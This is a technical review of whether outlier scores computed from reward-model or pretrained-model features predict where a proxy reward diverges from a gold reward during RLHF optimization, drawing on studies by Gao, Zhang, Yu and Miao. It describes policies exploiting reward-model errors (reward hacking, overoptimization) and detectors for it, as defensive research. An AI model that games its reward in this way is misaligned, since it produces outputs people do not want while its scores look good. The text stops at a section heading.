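# Testing reward-model outlier scores against gold-reward error: which feature space predicts it better

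## Proxy rewards, gold rewards and outlier scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The reward model's estimates tend to be good on responses like those in its training data, but optimization changes the responses and can produce ones that the reward model scores much too high.

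An outlier score is one proposed warning that a reward model's output may be wrong. It measures how far a response is from familiar ones, as a distance between vectors of a network's activations, and it helps only if it rises when the reward is wrong. The vectors can come from the reward model itself or from a language model that wasn't trained on preferences, and researchers disagree about which to use. Testing this requires a setting where the true reward is known for every response.

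### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward modelling starts from preference pairs. An annotator reads a prompt x with two responses and marks one as better, which gives a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard training objective from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each item i has a score r_i, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j depends only on the difference in scores:

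P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for parameters that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

averaged over the pairs. The loss is log 2, about 0.693, when the two responses score the same, and it approaches zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. Since only the difference enters, adding 10 to every score changes nothing (the constant could even vary from prompt to prompt). The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, as *OR Else* (2026) notes for its own reward model, and nobody can sensibly subtract one reward model's score from another's before putting both on a common scale.

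A reward model is usually built from a language model, which reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, the hidden state, for each token at each layer. Developers add a scalar head, a layer that maps the final-layer hidden state of the last token to a single number, and then train the whole network on preference pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a large reward model built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters. The standard training loss uses only the output at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) observes that the outputs at all earlier tokens go unused in both training and scoring. This matters when choosing which activations to measure distances between.

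### Optimizing against a proxy

In RLHF, the policy is the language model being optimized. Two common ways to optimize it are best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's parameters. Reinforcement learning updates the parameters, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes many small steps toward responses with higher reward. Practitioners often subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting policy.

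The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy π_init to the optimized policy π. For a given prompt x, it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_init(y|x) ) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that are rare under π_init. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n, most papers don't measure the KL divergence and instead use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, two responses are equally likely and one has the higher reward. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when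 each response is so improbable that the n samples rarely repeat. Long free-form answers should usually meet that condition, but one-word answers may not.

Every method optimizes only the learned reward, which is called a proxy because it stands in for what people want. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), the proxy reward almost always rises during optimization, while the true reward rises at first and then often starts to fall. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

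### The synthetic setup

Measuring the true reward with human annotators is expensive, because plotting it against optimization takes many labels at many levels of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a second reward model, called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the true reward. For this they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.

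1. The initial policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the higher score always won the label. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which the researchers held out 10% for validation.
3. On these labels they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized a policy (1.2 billion parameters in the main runs) against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and recorded both proxy and gold reward along the way.

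In step 4, the gold model scores the results but does not influence the optimization. Its score therefore shows what optimizing against the proxy achieved, by the same standard used to label the proxy's training data. For both methods, gold reward first rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues plotted this against d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy. They take the root because KL behaves like a squared distance, so that d behaves like a length. With gold reward set to zero at the start, the best-of-n results fit

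R(d) = d(α − β·d)

and the reinforcement learning results fit

R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

with separate values of α and β for each method. In both, α governs the early gain and β the loss that eventually overtakes it. A little calculus locates the turning points. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance, a slower decline. (The second formula has infinite slope at d = 0, and the researchers say it probably fails there.) The best-of-n form passed a real test. Having chosen it on data up to n = 1,000, they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve held.

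Larger proxies had smaller β, so their gold reward began to fall later. More training data also helped, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in reward, which affects how d should be used. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look quite different. One of the paper's examples used a small proxy of 12 million parameters and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and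 a gold reward of 0.55.

An outlier score should predict the gold-reward error, which is the proxy reward minus the gold reward once both are on a common scale. Assuming the scales here are comparable, the error is −0.25 for the sponge, 1.23 for the tornado and 0.40 for the pothole. Gold models have faults too, since this one scored the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do.

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the setup from open models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and also found overoptimization with a single proxy. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. The effect also occurs without a learned scalar reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rewards based on written grading criteria, and in its medical runs the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined,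 while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

Such a run produces an optimization trajectory, which is the sequence of policies that arises as optimization pressure increases, together with their sampled responses. Each saved policy is called a checkpoint. Every response on the trajectory has a proxy reward and a gold reward, and therefore an error, so an experimenter can test any outlier score by computing it for each response and checking whether it correlates with the error.

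### Why distance might track error

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between proxy and gold reward that matter here. The first is noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent error, and the gold reward and error are both normally distributed. Picking the response with the highest proxy reward then partly selects for positive errors, so gold reward rises by only a fraction of the increase in proxy reward, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)). With equal variances, gold reward rises by half a point for each point of proxy reward. Under this explanation, gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls.

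They explain the fall by distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy rewards length, and optimization then pushes answers to lengths where longer is no longer better. They expect this second mechanism to cause most of the downturn and to account for most of the β term, but they inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not test it directly.

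An outlier score is meant to detect the second mechanism. If the proxy goes wrong because responses are unlike familiar ones, then their distance from familiar responses should carry information about the error. But the score can't detect a lucky error on an ordinary-looking response, so even in the favourable case we should expect the correlation between distance and error to be well short of perfect.

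### Measuring the distance

An outlier score needs a feature space, which assigns a vector to each response, and a reference set, the responses that define what counts as familiar. The reference set could be the reward model's training data or a sample from the policy before optimization. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes the second option, using responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. The two options are nearly the same in the setup of Gao and colleagues, because the responses in the comparison data were sampled from the initial policy. They can differ a lot when the preference data comes from another source.

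The simplest score is the Euclidean distance from the mean of the reference vectors. Its weakness is that it treats all directions alike, although responses may vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If μ is the mean of the reference vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, the distance of a new vector z is

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

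In a two-dimensional example, the reference responses have variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. A response at offset (2, 0) from the mean and another at (0, 2) both have Euclidean distance 2. But the first is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four, so their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. The first response is ordinary for the reference set, while the second would be very rare.

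*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied this distance to the features of neural image classifiers and found it clearly better than Euclidean distance at spotting abnormal inputs. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) reports the same for text, by a wide margin. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) applied it to generated text by fitting one Gaussian distribution to the reference vectors; up to constants, the squared distance is then the negative log-probability of the new vector. The 2018 and 2022 papers both leave out the square root, which preserves the ranking of responses but turns the toy distances into 1 and 16, altering any ordinary linear correlation with reward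 error.

Even a small model's hidden states have thousands of dimensions (2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B), and the covariance matrix has no inverse unless the reference set contains more responses than that, so smaller reference sets need some regularization. The Gaussian assumption can also fail. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) showed that in many image models the score largely follows the length of the feature vector, so long vectors look like outliers and short ones look normal, whether or not they are. Scaling every vector to unit length before computing the distance improved detection across the 44 models tested. Reward models may not show the same gain, but testing for it takes little compute.

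### Where the features come from

Reward-model features are activations of the network after training on preference data. The natural place to read them is just below the scalar head. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) write the reward as r(x, y) = φᵀe(x, y), where e is the last-layer vector for prompt and response and φ is the weight vector of the head. The proxy's score therefore depends on the prompt and response only through e. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls this vector, read at the end-of-sequence token, the preference representation.

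Pretrained features are activations of a language model or text encoder that has had no preference training. It may be the model the reward model started from or an unrelated one. Pretrained features and reward-model features nearly coincide in *OR Else*, which keeps a pretrained Llama-3.2-1B frozen and trains only a small head with one hidden layer, so the features that enter the head are both.

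The network produces one vector per token, but the outlier score needs one per response. Last-token pooling takes the hidden state of the final token, while mean pooling averages the hidden states of all tokens. In a causal language model, each token's state depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole response. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) gives this as the reason to use last-token pooling. The case is stronger for a reward model, because training shapes that state to encode the reward.

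A plain pretrained model's last state serves to predict the next token, not to summarize the text. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) makes this point and adds that intermediate layers often give better text vectors than the final one. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites work reporting that the last state also depends heavily on the words nearest the end, and *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that the quality of last-token vectors drops sharply as texts get longer. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that mean pooling works better than any single token when a model represents its own generated text. Some encoders, such as Qwen3 Embedding, are exceptions because their developers trained the last token to represent the text. A sensible default is therefore the last token for a reward model, the mean for an ordinary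 pretrained model, and whatever pooling was used in training for a dedicated encoder. Comparing models under this default changes the pooling along with the training, so an experimenter has to separate the two effects before crediting either.

The choice of feature space can decide the result because the Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to directions in which the reference set barely varies. In the toy example, suppose the proxy's mistakes all lie along the first axis. The response at (2, 0) could then have a badly wrong reward but a distance of only 1, while the accurately rewarded response at (0, 2) is flagged as an outlier. Another network would represent the same two responses differently and might flag the first instead of the second. The open question is which features give a score that rises where the proxy is wrong.

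## The case for the reward model's own features

A proxy reward is a linear function of the reward model's last-layer features. If the preference data left the weights of that function poorly determined in some direction, the reward should be unreliable for responses that lie far out in that direction. An outlier score computed from the same features should flag those responses. A score computed from another network's features would measure distance in a space that the proxy doesn't use.

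Zhang, Ton and colleagues develop this argument most fully in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the published version of their 2024 paper. They expect the last-layer vector e to generalize well because the network learned its representation from a huge amount of text. They expect the unreliability to come from the head φ because it depends entirely on the preference data.

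They cite two lines of earlier work suggesting that a model's features can be good even when its head is bad. In studies of spurious correlations, researchers froze every layer of a network except the last, the head, and retrained it on a small dataset without the spurious pattern, which made the model much more robust. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, a language model fine-tuned on noisy labels still classified well after researchers fitted a head to correct labels.

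However, the argument depends on pretraining for the quality of e, and it would apply equally well to a frozen pretrained model with a trained head. It supports using the head's input features, regardless of what training produced them.

### From a confidence region to a score

Suppose that the true reward is also linear in the features, r* = φ*ᵀe, and that training on preference data produces an estimate φ̂ of the head. The error for a response is then (φ̂ − φ*)ᵀe. Nobody knows φ*, but statistical theory can supply a region that probably contains it. Zhang and colleagues summarize the training data in the matrix

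M = λI + Σ e(x, y) e(x, y)ᵀ

where the sum runs over every chosen and rejected response and the small constant λ keeps M invertible. Their confidence region states that, with probability 1 − δ,

√( (φ̂ − φ*)ᵀ M (φ̂ − φ*) ) ≤ b

where b grows as δ shrinks. This is an ellipsoid around φ̂. It is narrow in directions where the training responses had large components and wide in directions that they barely covered.

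The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this region into a bound on the reward error. It states that the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The error is the inner product of M^(1/2)(φ̂ − φ*) and M^(−1/2)e, so

|r̂ − r*| ≤ √( (φ̂ − φ*)ᵀ M (φ̂ − φ*) ) · √( eᵀM⁻¹e ) ≤ b √( eᵀM⁻¹e )

The outlier score is √(eᵀM⁻¹e). The factor b is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If 100 training responses are at (1, 0) and four are at (0, 1), then M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, ignoring λ. A new response at (1, 0) scores 0.1, and one at (0, 1) scores 0.5. The bound allows five times as much error in the direction with fewer training responses, but the actual error could be zero in both.

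The score also takes little computation. Once M⁻¹ is known, scoring each response takes about d² operations for d-dimensional features, while using an ensemble means keeping several reward models in memory and running them all.

So far the features were fixed, but a real reward model trains every layer. To cover this, Zhang and colleagues assume that the network is infinitely wide and that its neural tangent kernel matrix, which describes how training on one example shifts the outputs on others, is positive definite. In that limit, training moves the weights so little that the network behaves like a linear function of its parameters. The true reward then equals φ*ᵀe plus a bounded remainder, and the theorem becomes

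|r̂ − r*| ≤ b √( eᵀM⁻¹e ) + constant

They drop the constant when comparing responses. But the constant is an upper bound on a remainder that can vary between responses, and that variation could change which responses have the larger errors. They defend the assumption by citing earlier work that used a similar one to study language-model fine-tuning, with good results.

The theorem assumes infinite width. In that limit, fine-tuning hardly changes the features, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the reward model's features to the pretrained ones.

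### Vector length and paired data

Zhang and colleagues describe the score as a Mahalanobis distance, but unlike the version defined earlier, it uses an uncentred M, which sums the products eeᵀ without first subtracting the mean vector. The score therefore measures distance from zero, so doubling a vector doubles its score.

If the earlier toy reference set, with variances of 4 and 0.25, has its mean at (10, 0), a response exactly at the mean scores 0.98. A response at (5, 0) scores 0.49 and one at (15, 0) scores 1.47, although both are 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. These scores use M divided by the number of responses, which only rescales them. By the uncentred score, the short vector looks more familiar than the average response. Müller and Hein's finding that vector length can dominate Mahalanobis scores in image models is therefore a more direct concern here, and an experimenter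 should also compute the centred version.

A more serious mismatch comes from the preference data. Bradley-Terry labels carry information only about the difference between two responses, while M adds up the responses one at a time. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a linear reward on fixed features, and their confidence region uses the matrix

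Σ_D = (1/n) Σ ( e(x, y₁) − e(x, y₀) ) ( e(x, y₁) − e(x, y₀) )ᵀ

where y₁ and y₀ are the two responses in a comparison and n is the number of comparisons. Measured with this matrix, the error in the head is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The two matrices can differ sharply in which directions they treat as well covered. Suppose half of the prompts in the preference data came with two French answers and the other half with two English ones. No annotator compared a French answer with an English one, so the labels don't determine the head's weight on language. The difference matrix is zero in that direction, which correctly marks it as unknown, but M includes many answers in both languages and marks it as well covered. If the policy then shifts toward French answers because they get a higher proxy reward, the score of Zhang and colleagues would give little warning.

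This also casts doubt on their proof, whose confidence region comes from a result on bandit problems where each observation depends on a single feature vector. That result may not carry over to pairs, and the language example suggests that it doesn't in general.

A score based on differences needs something to subtract, such as the features of a reference response to the same prompt. AdvPO, the training method that Zhang and colleagues build on their score, partly uses differences. It penalizes the policy according to the gap between the average features of its responses and those of a set of reference responses, but it still scales that gap by M.

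Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for such a penalty. If the data cover good responses well enough, a policy that discounts poorly covered responses approaches the best policy at a rate of about 1/√n, where n is the sample size. In some problems, a policy that only maximizes the fitted reward can stay at least 0.1 short of the best, however large n becomes. Zhu and colleagues assume fixed features and suggest obtaining them by removing the last layer of a pretrained model. So the theory most often cited for penalizing poor coverage is, if anything, about pretrained features with a trained head.

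### The test against gold reward

Zhang and colleagues tested the score in a synthetic setup with two datasets, Anthropic HH (170,000 dialogues with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts).

1. They trained a gold reward model for each dataset, starting from Vicuna-13B for Anthropic HH and LLaMA-13B for TL;DR.
2. They relabelled half of the preference data with it. Each label was a random draw with the Bradley-Terry probability implied by the gold scores, so the better response didn't always win, and they then mislabelled a random 30% of the pairs.
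3. They trained a proxy from LLaMA-7B on these labels. Its validation accuracy was 0.69 on Anthropic HH and 0.76 on TL;DR.
4. They optimized a LLaMA-7B policy against the proxy with PPO for 1,500 steps, on prompts from the other half of the data. They set the KL penalty to zero to make overoptimization as severe as possible.
5. Every 10 steps they logged the generated responses and computed the proxy reward, the gold reward and the outlier score.

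(The 0.76 is a little odd. If 30% of the validation labels had also been flipped, a perfect copy of the gold model would agree with only about 70% of them. Either the validation labels were cleaner or "mislabelling" meant something milder than flipping.)

For comparison, the researchers used the disagreement within ensembles, measured as the variance of the reward across several models. One ensemble had three 7-billion-parameter models. The other had three 3-billion-parameter models, which roughly matches the total size of the single proxy. The first version of the paper has only plots of uncertainty against the gap between proxy and gold reward. The published version adds Pearson correlations:

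| Uncertainty measure | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer score, one 7B proxy | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Ensemble of three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The last-layer score matched the large ensemble on Anthropic HH and beat it on TL;DR, with about a third of the computation. The small ensemble failed on TL;DR, even when expanded to five models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that 3-billion-parameter models are too weak to capture the preferences, and that the size of the models therefore matters more than how many there are. They also repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter policy and proxy under the same gold models, and in the plots the last-layer score again rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward.

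These are the best published numbers in favour of reward-model features, but it is easy to read too much into them. Coefficients of 0.98 and 0.99 seem too high for single responses, whose errors are noisy, so they most likely describe averages at successive training steps. The gap grows fairly steadily along an unpenalized PPO run, and anything else that grows steadily will correlate with it. The number of training steps might predict the gap nearly as well as the outlier scores do.

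Part of the correlation may also be built in. Because the proxy reward is linear in e, the squared (centred) Mahalanobis distance in last-layer features is exactly the sum of two parts: the square of the proxy reward's z-score, measured against the reference set, and a contribution from all the remaining directions. PPO pushes the proxy reward far above its usual range, which adds to the distance and also tends to raise the error, since the error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. The uncentred score has a similar link. The effect is small for one response, because thousands of other directions contribute to the distance, but averaging over many responses could make it clear. Features from an unrelated encoder have no such guaranteed link, so a fair comparison should check how much of the correlation remains when the proxy reward is held fixed.

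#### The same features with a different formula

Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, which predicts a value at a new point from that point's similarity to known points and estimates the prediction's variance. They used the same last-layer vectors as inputs, with 2,000 random training responses as the known points. On Anthropic HH it behaved much like the main score. On TL;DR its uncertainty rose steeply between steps 100 and 500, when proxy and gold reward were still close, and then levelled off as the two rewards diverged.

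The formula probably explains this. The paper describes the usual similarity function, exp(−‖e − e′‖² / 2l²), where l sets the length scale. This function depends on plain Euclidean distance, so the variance levels off once a response is far from every known point. The main score scales each direction by its coverage and has no upper limit. With a linear similarity function, the Gaussian process becomes Bayesian linear regression, whose variance has nearly the same form as the main score, eᵀM⁻¹e. Both scores used the same features, so an outlier score can fail even when its feature space is good.

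#### The score as a training penalty

If the score identifies bad rewards, subtracting it from the reward during training should produce better policies. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses once in each order, and three people settled the cases where its judgments were inconsistent or tied.

The policy trained with the score subtracted from each response's reward beat ordinary PPO on 50% of 100 TL;DR prompts and lost on 30%. On 200 Anthropic HH prompts, it won 33.5% and lost 27%, a difference of 67 wins to 54 that could easily be due to chance. It also beat a policy penalized by the small ensemble, 64% to 26% on TL;DR and 39.5% to 31% on Anthropic HH. The full AdvPO method beat PPO by wider margins, 75% to 18% on TL;DR and 31% to 20% on Anthropic HH.

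The TL;DR results are convincing evidence that the penalty helps, but weaker evidence that outlier scores predict reward-model error, because a penalty on unusual responses can improve a policy just by keeping it close to the initial policy, as a KL penalty does.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty-aware reward models under a common evaluation, but it deliberately leaves out PPO and direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, on the grounds that policy training would confound the quality of the uncertainty estimates. That choice is sensible for the comparison, but it leaves untested whether the estimates remain reliable as a policy is optimized. Other researchers accept that preference training matters but consider outliers in ordinary reward-model features unreliable, so they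 compress the features before looking for outliers.

### Predicting the reward model's activations

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use reward-model features without computing a distance. They train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's activations on typical responses. On an unusual response, the predictor should do worse, and its squared error serves as the outlier score:

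α(x, y) = ‖ P(x, y) − T(x, y) ‖²

Here T is the hidden state after the first L layers of the frozen reward model (10 in the main setup) and P is the predictor's output. Best-of-n then selects the response with the highest r̂ − λα instead of the highest proxy reward r̂. The idea comes from curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching states where its predictions fail. Yu and colleagues penalize prediction failures instead, and call this caution.

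The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the proxy was a DeBERTa reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The predictor was trained on the policy's responses to training problems from GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics dataset. The reference set was therefore a sample from the unoptimized policy, and the predictor needed no preference labels. Because each answer is either correct or not, the study has exact ground truth in place of a gold reward model.

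As n grew, selection by the proxy alone reached a peak of 78.9% correct and then fell to 71.2% at n = 512. The researchers then added the penalty at several weights and compared reward-model features with random network distillation, an older method in which the predictor has to match a network with random weights. Accuracy at n = 512 was:

| Penalty weight | Reward-model features | Random-network features |
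|---|---|---|
| 0 (proxy reward only) | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1.0 (penalty only) | 79.8 | 72.9 |

At a weight of 0.8, reward-model features recovered nearly ten points, while random features recovered fewer than four. The rest of the method was roughly the same, so this result compares the feature spaces themselves. Yu and colleagues conclude that a useful score needs features with semantic content, and they credit the reward model's learned representation of the task.

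In the bottom row, the weight is 1.0, so the proxy reward drops out and the method picks the response that the predictor scores as most typical. That alone gives 79.8%. On harder benchmarks, the penalty alone beats the combination. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the proxy's accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% at n = 512, while the combination ended at 11.0% and the penalty alone at 22.1%, even though the predictor was trained only on GSM8K. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the proxy ended at 8.5%, the combination at 10.1% and the penalty alone at 11.9%. The score therefore seems to pick out good answers directly, by favouring typical ones, which is useful for selection but doesn't require the score to track where the proxy is wrong.

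Formatting probably accounts for some of the gain. The prompt told the model to end with the answer after a special marker. In one of the paper's examples, a long, incorrect solution without the marker ranked in the top 1% of 1,000 candidates by reward, and the penalty dropped it to 996th. In another, a short, correct solution with the marker rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues remark that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but some break the required format, and that the penalty filters these out. If the grader counted badly formatted answers as wrong, as this remark suggests, detecting a missing marker would improve accuracy even if the penalty detected no mathematical errors.

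#### Layers and predictors

On a subset of 100 problems with 100 responses each, final accuracy rose from 77% with two or four layers to 78% with six, 81% with eight and 84% with ten. This fits the view that deeper, more task-specific features are better, but each percentage point is a single problem. The researchers also deepened the predictor when they deepened the target, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of features.

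A predictor with the same structure as the target reconstructed its activations best, but simplified predictors gave higher final accuracy. The first had a reconstruction loss of 0.127 and an accuracy of 78.4% or 80.2%, depending on how it handled word embeddings, while the simplified ones had losses of 0.242 to 0.281 and accuracies of 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a very capable predictor also reconstructs unfamiliar responses well, so its error no longer separates them from familiar ones. An experimenter who tunes the predictor for the lowest loss may therefore get a worse outlier score and wrongly blame the features.

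#### What the theory assumes

The paper proves that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified model where responses are Gaussian vectors and both rewards are linear. The proxy matches the true reward inside a familiar subspace but can be arbitrarily wrong outside it, in directions that don't affect the true reward. The predictor trains only on vectors inside the subspace, so its error approximates the squared distance from that subspace.

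In this model, best-of-n gets a fixed share of the highest true reward among the n samples. The share is 71% if the proxy's spurious part varies as much as the true reward. Caution falls short of the highest true reward by less than a constant amount, however large n is, so its share approaches 100% as n grows.

The theoretical model assumes that the proxy is wrong only in unfamiliar directions, which an experiment would need to show. It also doesn't reproduce overoptimization, because the true reward under best-of-n keeps rising with n, only more slowly than it could. The target network in the proofs has random weights, so the theory predicts that random features should work, but in the experiment they did much worse than reward-model features.

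#### The missing comparison

Neither study tests pretrained features. Zhang and colleagues compare the last layer with ensembles and with another formula applied to the same vectors, and they leave the reward model's intermediate layers to future work. Yu and colleagues compare a trained network with a random one and show that learned features do better. They attribute the success to applying caution "on top of pre-trained features", which doesn't separate what the network learned from text from what it learned from preferences. A language model without preference training also has learned features with semantic content, and those could have done as well.

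The missing control would be simple to run in either setup. Zhang and colleagues could recompute M using vectors from the LLaMA-7B model from which they trained the proxy. Yu and colleagues could apply a new predictor of the same design to the same layer of the DeBERTa model as it was before preference training.

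## The case for a compressed preference representation

A reward model's hidden state encodes much information that has little to do with preference, such as a response's topic, language and format, so a response can be an outlier in that space for harmless reasons. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, train the reward model to discard such information. They argue that outliers in the resulting compressed space indicate reward hacking, meaning responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Their extended paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, concludes that outliers indicate reward hacking only in the compressed space. This is hard to reconcile with the high correlations that Zhang, Ton and colleagues found for ordinary last-layer features.

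### The information bottleneck

Let X be the text that enters the reward model, S the vector that represents it and Y the preference label. The method, called InfoRM, looks for a representation that maximizes

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The objective increases as S better predicts the label and subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for any other information S contains about the text.

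These quantities are too hard to compute for long texts, so Miao and colleagues optimize a lower bound. In place of the scalar head they put an encoder, which outputs a mean m and a scale t for each of K dimensions. The representation is a random draw from that Gaussian distribution,

s = m(x) + t(x) · ε

where ε is standard normal noise. A small decoder network g turns s into a reward. The loss for one preference pair is

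loss = −log σ( g(s_c) − g(s_r) ) + β (KL_c + KL_r)

where the last two terms are the KL divergences of the chosen and rejected responses' Gaussians from a standard Gaussian. Each dimension contributes ½(m² + t² − 1 − log t²). A dimension with m = 0 and t = 1 costs nothing, but it is pure noise. One with m = 2 and t = 0.1 gives a precise reading and costs 3.8 nats, which adds 0.38 to the loss at β = 0.1. A coin flip has a preference loss of 0.693, so the encoder should pay that price only for information that improves its predictions a lot. Miao and colleagues got their best policies with β = 0.1 and 128 dimensions, against 4,096 in the hidden state of a typical 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

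The bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the labels cheaply, which may not be what people care about. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, length helps to predict the labels and takes a single number to encode, so the objective gives no reason to drop it. (Policies trained against InfoRM did write shorter answers than those trained against a standard reward model, so it may do better than this argument suggests.)

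Compression can also remove information that affects the gold reward. If the labels rarely depended on factual accuracy, the encoder may discard information about it. Two answers that differ only in a false date could then get the same vector, and so the same proxy reward and the same value for any outlier score computed from that vector, even though their gold rewards differ.

### Two indices of hacking

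The 2024 paper measures outliers with the Cluster Separation Index. It groups the optimized policy's responses in the compressed space with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without being told how many to expect. For each cluster C_i, it computes the Euclidean distance d_i from the cluster's centre to the nearest response of the supervised fine-tuned model. The index is

CSI = Σ |C_i| · d_i

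With 900 responses in a cluster at distance 0.1 and 100 in a cluster at distance 5, the index is 90 + 500 = 590. It grows with the number of responses, so an experimenter has to keep that number fixed. The index may also mishandle scattered outliers, because the common implementation of DBSCAN gives all unclustered points one shared label and the paper's pseudocode loops over every label. Outliers on opposite sides of the reference set would then count as one cluster, with a centre that could lie among the ordinary responses.

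*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* replaces this with the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability:

1. Encode responses from the supervised fine-tuned model and from the optimized policy.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance from the supervised model's responses, and compute each policy response's squared Mahalanobis distance D².
3. If the reference vectors are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. Use it to compute the probability p of a distance at least this large.
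4. Flag responses with p below 0.01. The index is the flagged share.

In 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 for reference responses and the cutoff is about 168. The corresponding values of D are 11.3 and 13.0, so a response only 15% farther from the mean than usual counts as an outlier. A policy could exceed the cutoff without hacking the reward model. If its responses kept the same mean but had 31% more variance in every direction, the test would flag about half of them.

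Two footnotes describe adjustments that matter for replication. The researchers first apply a "locality-preserving mapping" to the vectors, which they say makes hacked responses easier to distinguish as outliers. The index therefore uses the mapped vectors rather than the raw bottleneck features, and a comparison with another feature space should apply the same mapping to both. They also enforce approximate normality by keeping only samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid. Removing the tails of the reference set shrinks its covariance, which inflates every distance and can push the false-alarm rate above the nominal 1%. One way to check is to run the test on fresh responses from the supervised model and see whether it flags about 1% of them.

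### A better match to paired data

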